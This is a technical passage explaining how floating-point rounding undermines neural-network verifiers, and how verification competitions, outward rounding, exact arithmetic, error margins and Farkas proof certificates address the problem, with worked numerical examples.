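In 2026 the organisers removed the tolerance on inputs and created a separate class for outputs that only nearly meet the conditions.

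| Input | Outputs computed by ONNX Runtime | Result | Effect on verifiers that answered UNSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the region | Meet the conditions exactly | Correct, full points | They lose 150 points |
| Inside the region | Miss the conditions by at most 0.0001 | "Correct with tolerance", full points | None |
| Outside the region | Any | Incorrect, loses 150 points | None |
| Inside the region | Miss the conditions by more than 0.0001 | Incorrect, loses 150 points | None |

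The input (0.25, 0.25) would now fail. A verifier that submitted (0.25001, 0.25001) would still earn full points, and so would one that correctly answered UNSAT. Contradictory answers can therefore still both earn points, but a near miss no longer counts as proof that the property is false.

Under the new rule, the exact value of each input also matters. A decimal limit such as 0.25001 has no exact binary form, and the nearest number the computer can store may lie slightly outside the box. A verifier that finds a counterexample on the edge therefore has to round it inwards.

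When two outputs are nearly tied, the result still depends on the computer. Suppose y₁ exceeds y₂ by a billionth in exact arithmetic, but rounding in ONNX Runtime makes y₂ larger. The input then counts as a genuine counterexample, and a verifier whose proof is correct for exact arithmetic loses 150 points. To make results reproducible, the organisers fixed the software versions and ran the check on a CPU. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of validity still depends on the implementation.

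### Outward rounding, exact fractions and a minimum lead

One way to prevent false proofs is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. On the three-digit computer, adding the small numbers first gives 101.6, so the bounds on y₁ become 101 and 102. These bounds contain the exact value and prove that y₁ is at least as high as y₂.

But a system that adds from left to right gets y₁ = 100, which is outside the bounds. Outward rounding keeps the proof valid for the formula, but the proof covers the running network only if the bounds allow for how that network computes its sums. Bounds computed for left-to-right addition are 100 and 104, which cover both results but no longer show which output is largest.

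Jia and Rinard consider outward rounding more practical than exact arithmetic, and recommend stating which implementations a verifier's results cover. PyRAT's developers report that it accounts for floating-point error when it runs on a CPU. In the 2026 competition they ran it on a machine with a GPU, where that guarantee may not apply.

A verifier that computes with exact fractions makes no rounding errors. However, each operation is slower, and the fractions can grow very long because every multiplication may lengthen the numerator and denominator. The verifier must also use exact arithmetic for everything it computes before the main search, such as the limits on each neuron. Even then, its answer applies only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that offers this. In the example, exact arithmetic correctly finds that y₁ is 101.6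 and exceeds y₂, while the left-to-right computer chooses y₂.

Requiring a minimum lead can close this gap. If rounding changes each score by at most e, a lead of more than 2e in exact arithmetic guarantees the same winner on the real computer. For a sum of n numbers, a standard limit on the error is roughly

(n − 1) × u × (the sum of their absolute values),

where u is the largest relative error from one rounding. It holds for every order of addition. On the three-digit computer u is 0.005, so the limit for y₁ is 4 × 0.005 × 101.6, or about 2. Its lead of 0.6 is too small to be safe.

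In Zombori and colleagues' network, u is 2⁻⁵³ and the three numbers added in C have a total size of about 2⁵⁵, so the limit on the rounding error is about 8, while C should never exceed 1. Calculating this limit would have shown that the verifier's answer was unreliable.

It is hard to find a limit on the whole network's rounding error that is small enough to be useful, because errors from one layer pass through the weights of the next and can grow. A fixed threshold, such as a lead of 0.001, is simpler but gives no guarantee, because an attacker can multiply all the scores. Jia and Rinard also reject the shortcut of proving robustness at ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, since the verifier's error could be larger than the difference.

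Another solution is to restrict the network to numbers that computers can add exactly. If every weight and every neuron's value is a whole-number multiple of a fixed step, the exact sums are also multiples of a fixed step. The computer can then round each result to the nearest multiple, which removes any error smaller than half a step. Verifiers can analyse such networks exactly, but researchers have studied robust training less for these networks than for ordinary ones.

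### A proof that a small program can check

A verifier can contain thousands of lines of code, any of which may have a bug. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) describes how a verifier can produce evidence for its answer. A much smaller program then checks that evidence with exact fractions, so the user has to trust only the smaller program.

Once every neuron is fixed as on or off, a branch of the search is a list of linear inequalities. We can write them as Av ≤ b, where v contains the variables. Multiplying inequalities by numbers that are zero or more and adding them up gives another inequality that must hold. If the variables cancel and the result is "0 is at most a negative number", the branch has no solution. A Farkas certificate is a list of multipliers y that does this:

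y ≥ 0, yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0.

The checker only has to test these three conditions. Such multipliers exist for every set of linear inequalities that has no solution.

In the three-neuron network, suppose each input can vary by up to 0.3 around the point (0.6, 0.6), so each ranges from 0.3 to 0.9. The query is whether y₂ can be the largest output or tie for largest. Neurons h₂ and h₃ are always on, but h₁ can be on or off, so there are two branches.

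| Branch | Inequality | Where it comes from | Multiplier | After multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ off | 2x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 1 | y₂ wins or ties | 1 | 2x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 1 |
| h₁ off | −x₁ ≤ −0.3 | Input box | 2 | −2x₁ ≤ −0.6 |
| h₁ off | −x₂ ≤ −0.3 | Input box | 2 | −2x₂ ≤ −0.6 |
| h₁ on | x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 1.5 | y₂ wins or ties | 1 | x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 1.5 |
| h₁ on | x₁ − x₂ ≤ −0.5 | h₁ is on | 3 | 3x₁ − 3x₂ ≤ −1.5 |
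| h₁ on | −x₁ ≤ −0.3 | Input box | 4 | −4x₁ ≤ −1.2 |

The first three rows add up to 0 ≤ −0.2 and the last three to 0 ≤ −1.2. Both are impossible, so neither branch contains a counterexample. Since h₁ must be either on or off, the two certificates together prove that y₁ wins throughout the box.

A complete proof also has to show that the branches cover every case and that each inequality comes from the network, the box or a split, and to justify treating h₂ and h₃ as always on. For such steps, Gokavarapu uses a second kind of certificate, in which the multipliers combine known inequalities into the new one. Here, x₁ ≥ 0.3 immediately implies that h₂ is on, and x₂ ≥ 0.3 immediately implies that h₃ is on.

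The verifier can still search for the multipliers with fast, rounded arithmetic. If it returned 2.9999999 instead of 3 in the second branch, x₂ would not quite cancel. The program could then remove the remainder by adding a tiny multiple of −x₂ ≤ −0.3 and adjusting the multiplier for x₁. The total would still be about −1.2, so the corrected certificate would be valid.

Proofs get large mainly because of the number of branches. Each certificate can be short, since it needs at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers for d variables. The certificates above use three, the maximum for two variables. But a search tree with k splits has up to k + 1 final branches, and each needs its own certificate. Reluplex made 548,496 splits for property 6, so a proof from the same search could contain more than half a million certificates.

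The competition does not yet require proofs of UNSAT answers, but Ladner and colleagues list them as a longer-term goal.

A Farkas certificate is still a proof about real numbers, but it can include a safety margin against rounding. If we replace "y₂ wins or ties" with "y₁ leads by at most t", the right-hand side of that inequality increases by t in each branch. The same multipliers then give 0 ≤ −0.2 + t and 0 ≤ −1.2 + t, both impossible for any t below 0.2. The two certificates prove that y₁ leads by at least 0.2 throughout the box. In a network this small, 32-bit rounding changes the scores by only about a millionth, so y₁ still wins when a computer runs the network.
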